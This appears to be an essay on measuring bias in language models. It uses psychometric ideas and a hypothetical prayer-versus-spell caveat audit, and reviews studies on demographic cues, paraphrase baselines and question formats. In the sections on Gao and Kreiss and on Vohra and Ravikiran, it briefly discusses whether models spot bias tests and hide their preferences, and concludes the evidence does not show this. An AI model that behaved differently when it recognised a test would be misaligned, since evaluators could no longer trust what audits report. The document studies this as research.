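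A questionnaire that covers both religion and witchcraft shows how hard this is even with human respondents. Jerome Tobacyk and Gregory Milford gave 61 items to 391 students at Louisiana Tech University and published the original Paranormal Belief Scale in 1983. *A Revised Paranormal Belief Scale* (Tobacyk, 2004) presents the 26-item revision, in which people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its seven subscales include Traditional Religious Belief and Witchcraft. The scale includes both "I believe in God" and "Black magic really exists" because Tobacyk defines the paranormal as anything that would violate basic principles of science if it were genuine.

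Several of his revisions dealt with construct-irrelevant variance. People could agree with "Some people have the ability to predict the future" while thinking of weather forecasters, so he replaced the precognition items. The correlation between answers to that subscale four weeks apart rose from 0.60 to 0.81. He also dropped items on voodoo and Bigfoot, which many respondents in Finland, Germany and Poland didn't recognise.

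Translators sometimes have to change an item to keep it equivalent. Drinkwater, Denovan and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment of the Dimensionality and Factorial Structure*, mention a Turkish version that replaced the Loch Ness monster, which would have meant less to Turkish respondents, with a monster from Lake Van. Auditors face a similar choice between keeping the same word in both prompts and using a word with the same role. The closest pagan counterpart to "prayer" may sometimes be "spell", even though the two words differ in almost every way an auditor can measure.

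Lange, Irwin and Houran (2000) made the main criticism in *Top-down purification of Tobacyk's Revised Paranormal Belief Scale*. They analysed answers from 560 people, mostly undergraduates, and found the expected seven factors, which are groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. But many items worked differently depending on respondents' age, gender or both, and simulations indicated that this bias had produced the seven factors. Removing the biased items left two related clusters, named New Age Philosophy and Traditional Paranormal Beliefs, neither of which showed a significant gender difference.

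The traditional cluster has five items, including two about witchcraft and spells and two about the devil and about heaven and hell. In this analysis, spells and Christian beliefs fell in the same cluster, and astral projection and mind over matter fell in the other, though an auditor might assume that a spell and a Christian belief are opposites.

Drinkwater and colleagues compared ten possible structures in a much larger sample of 3,744 people. Lange's two clusters fitted badly, scoring 0.764 on an index where anything above 0.90 is adequate. The best structure scored 0.945 and combined one general factor of paranormal belief with Tobacyk's original seven. The scale also passed all three levels of invariance for gender, so the difference between women's average of 85.4 and men's of 69.8 is probably real. *Measuring Paranormal Beliefs* (Matas, Munar and colleagues, 2024) reports invariance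 between the sexes too, in an extended version given to 6,584 people in Spain, after reversed items were removed.

These results answer only part of the criticism. Lange had found bias by both gender and age; Drinkwater and colleagues tested gender but not age. They also judged invariance from the fit of the whole model, which can look fine even when a few items are biased. A good fit for seven factors doesn't refute Lange's argument that biased items can create those factors.

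It is still unclear whether religion and witchcraft are one construct or two. In the Drinkwater data, the witchcraft subscale correlates at 0.49 with the religion subscale and at 0.64 with belief in psychic powers. *Introducing the modified paranormal belief scale* proposes separate scores for religious and "classic" paranormal beliefs because earlier studies disagreed about how paranormal belief relates to conventional religiosity. A scale that includes items about God will correlate with churchgoing partly because of those items.

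Lange's clusters overlap even more, correlating at 0.81 among 2,011 British adults in Dagnall, Drinkwater and colleagues (2026), *Distinguishing paranormal belief and paranormal involvement*. This suggests poor discriminant validity, but Dagnall and colleagues cite earlier work in which the traditional cluster predicted more distress and the New Age cluster didn't. Cronbach and Meehl's method would treat that difference as a reason to keep the clusters separate. Researchers still disagree about what a 26-item scale measures after four decades and thousands of respondents, so an auditor with one pair of prompts should make only modest claims.

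There are also smaller problems with wording. Respondents often seem to miss the "not" in the item "Mind reading is *not* possible", and the item fits poorly with the others on psychic powers even though it covers the same subject.

### When the questions vary and the respondent doesn't

Psychologists detect a biased test item by giving many people the same questions, then comparing responses to that item between people from different groups whose other answers suggest they hold the belief equally strongly. An auditor who gives different versions of a question to a single model can't make this comparison, because there is only one respondent.

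In *Taking a Step Back*, a thesis on measuring bias in language models, Van der Wal (2026) points out that anyone who borrows from psychometrics has to decide what counts as a test-taker. It could be a model, the earlier model it came from, or one model under a particular set of standing instructions. It is also harder to find hundreds of distinct models than hundreds of human volunteers.

Psychologists consider two versions of a test interchangeable if they lead to similar conclusions about the same test-takers, a property known as parallel-form reliability. With enough models as test-takers, an auditor could apply this standard to the prayer prompt and the spell prompt. But the prompts would pass only if models added caveats to both about equally often, so the gap the auditor hopes to report would disqualify them. Evidence of equivalence therefore has to come from something other than the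 outcome, such as human readers' judgments of whether the two requests are equally clear, formal and risky.

The analogy works better if the requests are the test-takers and the model's decision to add a caveat is the item. Then θ is how much a request deserves a warning, the group is the tradition it comes from, and the condition becomes

P(caveat | need for a warning, tradition) = P(caveat | need for a warning)

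Comparing requests that carry the same risk is close to what most people mean by equal treatment. It also allows for the possibility that spells need more warnings than prayers overall. An auditor could have nurses rate a large set of requests for risk, then compare caveat rates among requests with the same rating. Suppose the model warned about 3% of harmless prayers and 20% of harmless spells, but about 70% of risky requests of either kind. The bias would then be limited to harmless requests, and a single overall comparison would not show this.

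The nurses' ratings are the weak point of this method. Psychologists estimate θ from a person's answers to the other items, whereas the auditor has to estimate it from a source outside the model. If the nurses are suspicious of the word "spell", they will rate spells as riskier than they are and make the model look fairer than it is. The auditor could reduce this bias by showing them only the instructions in each answer, without the name of the practice.

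A questionnaire that works on people may also fail to measure the same thing in a model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. For 10 of the models, the grouping of items on a work engagement scale matched the human pattern no better than random shuffling of the items could. The models also used less of the rating scale. A typical respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for the humans.

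That narrower spread affects how large the effect of a swap looks. Changing the employee's role moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 that separated the real groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, isn't comparable with the human difference when calculated from paired model answers, and can rank the swaps differently. An auditor who compares models with people should report the shift in human standard deviations.

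### Four ways to signal the same group

*Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's tests directly to language models. Researchers often change one cue that signals a user's race or gender and report how the model's advice changes. Tonneau and colleagues asked whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion.

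They used four kinds of cue: a first name given as a note in the model's memory, an explicit note such as "User is a Black male", a past conversation between a model and a person from the group, and a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. They used the translation, which changed "I have had" to "I done had", only as a cue to race.

The questions were expanded from 501 existing prompts to 4,440 on health, 5,000 on salaries and 5,000 on law. A user might ask whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. Models had to reply with yes, no or a number. The three models were two small ones, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and GPT-5.2, then a frontier model.

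For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. They then calculated how closely these shifts matched across prompts. The main results for race are below.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
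| Same group, different collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit notes | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The choice of cue changed the pattern of answers much more than the choice of group did. Results for gender were similar. An auditor who repeated her test with a second list of names would have found almost perfect agreement, and could easily have missed that dialect gives a different result.

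The 0.98 correlation would not reveal a shift that is the same on every prompt. If a model suggested $5,000 less to Black users for every job, the correlation between the groups would still be 1. A high correlation may also be desirable. A physician had checked that the right advice on the health questions didn't depend on demographics, so a model that treated everyone alike should score close to 1. Tonneau and colleagues call the result weak discriminant validity, but Campbell and Fiske's test assumes that the things being compared ought to differ.

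All the shifts are differences from the same no-cue answer, so chance variation in that answer raises all the correlations. But chance probably lowers the dialect correlations, because each question had only one dialect translation, while the name results average over many names.

The comparisons of outcomes are stronger evidence. Names and past conversations mostly produced little average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit notes often produced more. On identical legal questions, some cues led GPT-5.2 to give Black users more favourable advice and others led it to give them less favourable advice, so researchers using different cues could have published opposite conclusions about the same model.

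### Why the cues disagreed

Tonneau and colleagues investigated two causes, using only LLaMA-3.1 8B. They first asked the model to guess the user's race. It correctly identified 99.4% of Black users from explicit notes, about 15% from dialect, between 5% and 12% from names, and under 2% from past conversations. It guessed "White" for nearly everyone else. A small gap may therefore only mean that the model didn't infer race from the cue, just as employers don't recognise some names as Black.

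As the researchers acknowledge, a forced guess is an imperfect guide to what affects the model's advice. Some of the names are also cues to religion, as well as to race and, as in hiring studies, social class. One list of Black men's names includes Ahmad, Mohammad and Omar, and one list of White names includes Yitzchok and Rivky.

The other cause was reading level. The kind of cue explained 45% of the variance in the prompts' Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling needed to read a text. Past conversations raised the grade by about five years, while dialect lowered it by about 0.65.

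On the health questions, each extra grade of reading level was also associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in how often the model answered yes, after accounting for the model's guess about the user's race and the race the cue was meant to signal. The five grades that came with a past conversation would correspond to a drop of more than 6 points. The cued race was associated with a difference of only 0.3 points, and the model's guess that the user was Black with a difference of 5.9. These are associations, and a past conversation also changes a prompt's length and topic, so the drop may come from something other than reading level.

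The study has limits that matter for audits of caveats. The models had to answer in one word or number, so they couldn't explain their answers or add a warning. GPT-5.2 ran once per condition with its reasoning switched off, and newer models may respond differently. The questions were American and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

The basic design would still work for the prayer/spell case. An auditor could signal paganism through the word "spell", a note that the user is Wiccan, or a past conversation about a solstice ritual, and use matching cues for Christianity. If only "spell" raised the caveat rate, that would be good evidence that the model reacts to requests for spells, but not that it reacts to pagans.

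### How far measurement theory carries over to AI

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made an early case for this approach in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which applied validity and reliability to claims that an algorithm is fair. Van der Wal and colleagues extended it to bias in language models in a 2024 paper. Concern about construct validity has since spread beyond bias. Tonneau and colleagues cite *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and others, as evidence of widespread problems in benchmarks of model performance.

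Van der Wal's examples show why it is useful in practice to distinguish a construct from its measure. Researchers have adapted CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype benchmark with many faulty pairs, for chat models by adding instructions. One version uses the question "Which sentence better reflects reality?" Another presents a sentence and has the model say whether it illustrates a stereotype. A model that chooses the stereotype in the first version may be endorsing it, while a model that says yes in the second has only recognised it. Treating the two instructions as interchangeable would therefore count recognising a stereotype as endorsing it, or the reverse.

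He also warns against relying on consistency, because a test that repeated the same item many times would be perfectly consistent but no more informative than the single item. Scores also may not be proportional to bias, so a caveat gap of 30 points isn't necessarily twice as unfair as one of 15.

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, suggest using disagreement between measures to find the conditions under which a bias appears, rather than treating it as a failure. They compare a study in which models consistently matched men's names with jobs such as surgeon with another in which a model scored men's and women's résumés equally. These results can both be right. On this view, the varying results in the Tonneau study partly reflect how models behave, and averaging them into one "racial bias score" would lose information.

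The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test can be valid only if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. Messick was less strict, judging validity by how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores. Tonneau and colleagues raise a concern close to Borsboom's, concluding that models' responses to demographics don't seem to reflect a single hidden variable that every cue reveals. If a model has no general attitude to paganism, better prompts won't measure one, although they can still show that it treats particular requests unequally.

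Morehouse and colleagues suggest applying what psychologists call the correspondence principle, which holds that a measure predicts an outcome best when the two are equally general or specific. In one study they describe, people's attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted their responses to a case of hair discrimination at work better than their general attitudes to Black people did. By the same reasoning, an audit using prompts about spells before surgery should predict fairly well how a model handles similar requests, but much less well what it would tell a Wiccan who asks about salaries.

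## How much of a language model's reaction is to the wording alone?

When Tonneau and colleagues compared cues for race, some of the disagreement between the cues seemed to come from reading level, which has nothing to do with race. Other properties of a prompt's wording can also change a model's answers. An auditor who finds that a model adds more caveats to spells than to prayers needs to know how much of that gap any change of wording would have produced.

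### Rare words

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is to a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the word after the words before it:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each additional bit halves the probability.

Two words can differ in surprisal by far more than the effect a researcher is looking for. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, re-examined a test of whether GPT-2 had learned when an English verb can appear without its object. In "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", "who" supplies the object of "bother", so adding "you" after "bother" would be ungrammatical. The test checked whether the model gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" in that position. The surprisal was 22.98 bits for "soon"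 and 4.14 bits for "you", which makes "you" about 470,000 times as probable.

Most of that gap seems to come from the words being compared rather than from a failure of grammar. It was nearly as large, at 17.57 bits, in a version with "that" instead of "who", where "you" is correct. "You" is much more common than "soon", and "bother you" is an ordinary phrase. Across 8,064 items, the average gap between the compared words was about 11.5 bits, a factor of nearly 3,000 in probability.

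Pistotti and colleagues wrote new sentences in which the measured word stayed the same and only an earlier "who" or "that" changed. The average effects ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 bits, and GPT-2 passed all four of their tests. A gap of 11.5 bits between different words would have obscured effects of that size.

This problem affects an audit that compares the probabilities of "prayer" and "spell" in the same blank, but not an audit of caveat rates, because that audit compares how often the same kind of output follows two different prompts.

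A rare word in the prompt could still affect what the model does next. White and Arase tested this for grammar in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*. They started with BLiMP, a large collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and replaced the content words with words of a chosen frequency. For example, "Irene hired that man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator", and its ungrammatical partner, which has "those" instead of "that", got the same replacements. For two of the four models they tested, the table gives the share of pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

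| Content words | Zipf scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mostly common | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Common replacements | 3.6–5.0 | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Rare replacements | 2.2–3.0 | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Very rare replacements | 1.2–2.0 | 70.8% | 74.9% |

Rarer words made whole sentences much less probable, but the models' preference for the grammatical sentence barely changed. Most of the loss in accuracy came from replacing words at all, even with common ones. White and Arase point out that replacement also makes sentences less plausible and changes their register. An auditor who matches two words on frequency could therefore still end up with one natural prompt and one odd one, and that oddness may affect the model more than a difference in word frequency would have.

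These results don't rule out word frequency as the cause of a caveat gap. Both sentences in a BLiMP pair contain the same rare words, so much of the effect of rarity cancels. Only one of the auditor's prompts contains "spell". Preferring correct grammar is also a different task from deciding whether to warn someone. The auditor can test rarity more directly with a harmless pair of words that differ similarly in frequency, perhaps "poem" and "sonnet". If requests for a sonnet for the friend get no more caveats than requests for a poem, rarity is a poor explanation for the caveats on spells.

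### Hedges, tag questions and names

The tone of a request can affect the style of the answer. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". The other removed them. The researchers then sent both versions to GPT-4 and three smaller models.

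The hedged requests generally got plainer answers, with shorter words, easier sentences and a less formal style. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications, and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. These measures describe style and don't show that the letters were worse, and plenty of employers would prefer the plainer ones. Word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

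In a further experiment, Van Koevering and Field told the model to sign the document with a common man's or woman's name. The names had almost no effect, while the effects of style were about as large as before. An auditor who varied only the names would have found equal treatment and missed the difference in how the model responds to the way many women write. The name in a requested signature is a weak clue to the user's gender, so this result doesn't show that models ignore gender when it is obvious.

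The plain answers might copy the tone of the requests. To check, the researchers tried to predict each property of the answers from the same property of the requests. For emails, the formality of the request explained only 3.7% of the variance in the formality of the answer. The hedged requests had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers, but the answers were equally polite.

These checks don't rule out another explanation. One of the example requests begins "Let's compose an email together", and the model offered to help and then suggested a draft. The direct version got only the email. If the scores cover the whole answer, as the example suggests, some of the lost formality comes from the chat around the email, which is arguably a response to the word "together". Several features also changed at once, so the experiment can't identify which mattered.

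### The rest of the prompt

Auditors also influence results through the question they build around the swapped word. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models prompts about physical attributes, such as having a moustache, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Some prompts mentioned gender and some didn't. Some gave an instruction, while others were unfinished sentences for the model to continue. For two versions of a prompt, the shift was

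½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

summed over the three pronouns. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves elsewhere. Most models averaged about 0.5. Mentioning gender or giving an instruction made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published benchmarks, the bias scores changed and in some cases reversed.

Models may have learned to give more neutral answers to anything that resembles a bias test. The researchers don't infer that models know they are being tested, since differences between bias tests and other text in the training data could have the same result. Some of the shift may also come from models following instructions, because one of the edits changed the question by replacing "the word that comes to mind" with "the gendered pronoun that comes to mind". Oddly, though, that edit led to more use of "they".

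The shifts looked larger when the researchers counted the pronouns that models chose instead of using the probabilities, because a small change near 50% can flip the choice. The same can happen with caveats if the auditor sets the model to always give its most probable answer. A slight change in probability can then look like a switch from never warning to always warning.

*Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose "he" or "she" for a person in a sentence, such as a mechanic who had completed a repair. Kumar, Flint and colleagues then added a sentence before the question and kept the question the same. The added sentence used "his" or "her" for somebody else, such as the mechanic's customer, so it gave no information about the mechanic's gender.

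Without the extra sentence, four of the five models made choices that correlated with people's stereotypes about the roles. With it, nearly all of these correlations became too weak to detect, and in most models the customer's pronoun predicted the mechanic's pronoun better than anything else the researchers measured. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs tested, varying by model, the choice depended on the context in a way that average effects couldn't account for, so a researcher couldn't have corrected for the extra sentence by subtracting a fixed amount.

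The stereotypes may still have mattered. If a model outputs "she" almost every time "her" has just appeared in the text, a stereotype has little variation left to explain. Either way, the gap between two bare prompts may not predict how a model behaves in the long conversations people often have with it.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

If models react to so many incidental changes, an auditor needs to compare the effect of her swap with the effect of an edit that shouldn't matter. *Quantifying Social Biases* (2022) reports that 33% of test templates led to a different verdict about gender bias in sentiment analysis after edits meant to preserve their meaning.

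Yang and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. They use a paraphrase baseline, the change in answers that comes from rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. For each original prompt p, they make a version t with the swap and a paraphrase b. They measure how far each edit moves the model's answer, and calculate

Δ = d(p, t) − d(p, b)

The next step is a one-sided paired test of whether the mean Δ is above zero, which would mean that the swap changes answers more than the paraphrase does on average.

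The distance d can be a simple flip, counted as 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues recommend measures based on the model's probabilities, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after an edit, and M is their average, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities that don't overlap. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most probable answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is about 0.02. In simulations, the divergence detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

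The paraphrase also has to change about as much of the prompt as the swap does. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a medical prompt, a small Llama model changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they changed 60% of the tokens. An auditor who compared a one-word swap with a rewritten paragraph could therefore miss a real effect. So the researchers measured how much of the prompt each swap changed and had GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to write a paraphrase that changed a similar share.

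The method found matching paraphrases for 98% of the edits that swapped or removed a patient's gender. One replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". For longer rewrites, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough to the target amount of change. The rest changed too little, which makes the rewrites' effect look larger than it is, so this mismatch can't explain a failure to find an effect.

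Their first test used 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, excluding those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, while paraphrasing changed 14.1%. The difference of about seven questions could easily be chance. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender had a small effect beyond paraphrasing in the larger model.

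The researchers then revisited MedPerturb, which had reported that changes in gender and style affected models' triage decisions more than those of human experts. Two models each answered three yes-or-no questions about 100 patients. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges, or added colourful language such as exclamations. Measuring change in five ways gave 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

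A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer changed 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than with a paraphrase. As a negative control, they kept that question but made the patient a year older. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant. The test can detect a very large effect and mostly doesn't flag a trivial one, but these two controls are little help in judging how well it detects effects in between.

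Repeated sampling is a weaker check than comparison with a paraphrase. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edited prompt changed answers more than asking the original question again did. In 12 of those 14, the edit didn't change answers more than the paraphrase did. The two tests use different statistics, so the paraphrase may not be the only reason those 12 dropped out.

The paraphrase comparison doesn't always make an effect go away. On Bias-in-Bios, a set of real biographies, the researchers asked two Qwen models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, before and after swapping all the gendered words. This time they had a direction in mind and used the regression

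Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and the paraphrased one, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 in both models, far beyond what chance would produce. Changing a biography from male to female therefore cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The larger model usually gave one answer such a high probability that this rarely changed its final choice, and the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

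### What the comparison can miss

Flip rates and divergences don't measure the direction of a change, so a swap can have a clear effect even if it flips no more answers than a paraphrase does. In a hypothetical example, an auditor edits 100 requests for prayers in two ways and gets the following results.

| Edit | Caveats gained | Caveats lost | Answers flipped | Change in caveat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
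| "Prayer" to "spell" | 14 | 0 | 14% | +14 points |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 |

A comparison of flip rates finds nothing, yet people who ask for spells get more warnings and people who rephrase a prayer don't.

Yang and colleagues' most striking null result comes from DiscrimEval, a benchmark Anthropic researchers published in 2023. Each prompt describes a decision, such as whether to approve a request, and gives the person's age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues used 70 scenarios and compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles. In the larger Llama model, changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase in either model.

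The researchers measured only the size of each change here, not its direction. In the larger model, all six of the race and gender contrasts raised the log-odds of "yes", by between 0.33 and 1.00. These six aren't independent, since they share the same scenarios and use the same white man for comparison. The reported tests don't show whether paraphrases also push answers towards "yes" on average. The size of the change was indistinguishable from the effect of rewording, but that doesn't mean the model treats the profiles alike. The researchers themselves read their null results as a failure to tell the two effects apart.

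Their re-analysis of Q-Pain, a test of racial bias in pain treatment, has a different weakness. They found 5 significant differences between groups in GPT-2 Large, and for 4 of them a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. Two effects can both be significant when one is much larger than the other, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference would be.

The paraphrases may also change a prompt's meaning. A doctor might well care whether an ache is "somewhat" or "fairly" intense, whereas the researchers chose cases in which gender shouldn't matter. They acknowledge that when a paraphrase changes the meaning, the gender swap needs a larger effect to stand out from the effect of paraphrasing.

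The larger limitation for a prayer/spell audit is that no paraphrase of the surrounding text can remove the connotation of the swapped word. A rough way to write the result of one swap is

change in caveat rate = concept + connotation + incidental wording

Replacing a word with a near-synonym gives a baseline for how much the model reacts to a change in wording alone. Suppose that replacing "short" with "brief" in the request for a prayer raises the caveat rate from 4% to 5%, while replacing "prayer" with "spell" raises it to 31%. The auditor can conclude that the model doesn't react this strongly to every one-word edit, but she still can't tell whether it reacts to magic or to the reputation of the word "spell".

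Averaging over more paraphrases won't remove the effect of connotation. Incidental changes of wording shift the answers in different directions and tend to average out, but the connotation of "spell" shifts them the same way in every prompt that contains the word. A directional test like the one on Bias-in-Bios would detect that shift but couldn't show that the concept caused it.

### Naming what usually goes unsaid

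In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) examined a connotation that comes from naming a group at all. A journal published the paper in January 2026 as *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. People tend to name a group only when it isn't the default, a habit that linguists call markedness and that Blodgett and colleagues had also described. A template that inserts a racial adjective for every group therefore produces ordinary phrases for some groups and strange ones for others.

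The researchers put adjectives for six racial groups into templates such as "It was a splendid show of {race} heritage". They had models label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and counted how often a sentence that wasn't negative got a negative label. For each group, the bias score was

gap = the group's error rate − the average error rate of all the groups

On the main set of templates, most models wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative more often than average. Models often made a similar error with sentences about African Americans. The results were similar whether the researchers trained the models for the task or only prompted them. The models were small and most are now old. In the two newest, the rate of this error varied least between groups.

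Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "White president" are so unusual that the test gives misleading results, and they don't believe that the models are prejudiced against white people. Their explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of unusual wording. Unusual wording also can't easily explain the similar results for African Americans, whose race writers do tend to mention.

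Besides being unusual, "white heritage" often appears in arguments about race, and some of the people who write it are white nationalists. A negative label may be a sensible guess about a sentence containing the phrase, even if the template's author meant the sentence to be positive. In that case, the model is responding to the contexts in which the phrase usually appears, as it might with "spell". Adding a version with no adjective, "a splendid show of heritage", would help to separate the effect of naming any group from the effect of naming this one.

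This bias would still appear against a paraphrase baseline, because changing "splendid" to "magnificent" leaves "White heritage" in place, and that phrase pushes the label in the same direction each time. A template can also seem biased only because the model is unstable, and the paraphrase baseline is the right check for that. Auditors need to consider both problems, because fixing one does not fix the other.

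### When the format changes the verdict

Auditors have reported opposite biases in similar models, and the format of the question is one possible cause. Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested models on requests for charitable aid. The models favoured people from ethnic minorities when rating each request separately, but penalized some of the same groups when ranking several requests side by side.

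Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 existing profiles for each area with 40 names that signal race and gender. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four applications. The study used 40,726 requests, including follow-up experiments.

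The reversal didn't appear. The main analysis compared four groups in three areas and three formats, and none of the 36 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than white applicants, which is about half the advantage in *FairFund-Bench* and too uncertain to count as a finding.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their null results could rule out by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checking whether the analysis recovered them. It recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The largest ranking penalty in *FairFund-Bench* was 0.067 positions, so the analysis wasn't sensitive enough to show whether a penalty that small existed. A larger follow-up on hiring excluded a penalty of that size for Black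 applicants, but the question is still open for lending and triage.

Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike the earlier ones. A model that has to rank four otherwise identical applications could rely on the name or the position in the list. Part of the original reversal may come from forcing that choice.

The ranking experiment shows why a perfectly matched set can be uninformative. The researchers varied whether the four applications were identical apart from the name or a minor detail, and whether race differed among them. They also asked the models what each request was for, first with a list of options and then without one.

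| Four applications in one prompt | Tied | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, race varies | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, hobby or neighbourhood varies | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, race varies | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, race doesn't vary | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models gave tied ranks just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties in the first row don't show that the models spot the test and hide their preferences. The instructions allowed equal ranks and the applications were practically the same, so a tie was the natural answer. Race didn't vary in the last row's prompts, so the idea of a bias test in the models' answers came from the list of options.

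Prayer and spell requests are less likely to look like a test when they are sent in separate conversations. When the models were given one application at a time, none of their open-ended answers described the request as a test of bias. Showing a model both prompts and asking whether it would treat them differently would make the test more obvious.

The paper's title overstates its results. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049. The uncertainty is large enough that either effect could be the larger one. Changing the format, rewording the instructions, or having the models submit their decisions through a software tool didn't change the conclusion about race.

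The best example of an audit producing a false verdict comes from a smaller experiment on rewording the instructions, in which Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. Under one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43. An auditor could mistake this gap for a penalty triggered by the wording, but the same applications already differed by 0.43 points under the original instructions. When the researchers redistributed the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17. An auditor who tests prayers and spells in several situations could make the same mistake by discarding unusable answers, if that leaves more surgery requests among the spells and more exam requests among the prayers.

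## What have audits of religious, spiritual and political prompts measured?

No published audit seems to have compared religious requests with matched occult ones, such as a prayer and a spell for the same friend. The nearest studies asked models for advice about changing religion, ratings of spiritual claims, or help with opposing political arguments. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) asked three small models about both God and 13 supernatural items, including magic and astrology, but it used different scales for the two. It also asked whether these things exist instead of asking for help with them, and a model that denies magic is real could still write a spell without comment.

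### Conversion in both directions

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 and Grok 4.20. In each prompt, a user says that she has belonged to one religion all her life, now feels drawn to another, and asks what the model thinks. The prompts covered every ordered pair of 14 affiliations, including atheist and agnostic, for a total of 182 conversions. GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

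For each religion r, J_r is the average rating of answers to people who want to join it, and L_r is the average for people who want to leave it. With R religions, a model's asymmetry is

Asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |J_r − L_r|

A model that encouraged every conversion equally would score 0, and so would one that discouraged them all equally.

Reversing each pair controls for a lot. The prompt about moving from Judaism to Buddhism contains the same words as the prompt about moving the other way, so the two match in length and word frequency. Suppose that each label changes the rating by some amount c wherever it appears, perhaps because a rare label makes the model more hesitant. Suppose it also adds an amount a when it names the destination and subtracts a when it names the religion the user is leaving. Then

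rating(A → B) − rating(B → A) = 2(a_B − a_A)

and c drops out. "Prayer" and "spell" don't allow this, because each word appears in only one of the two prompts.

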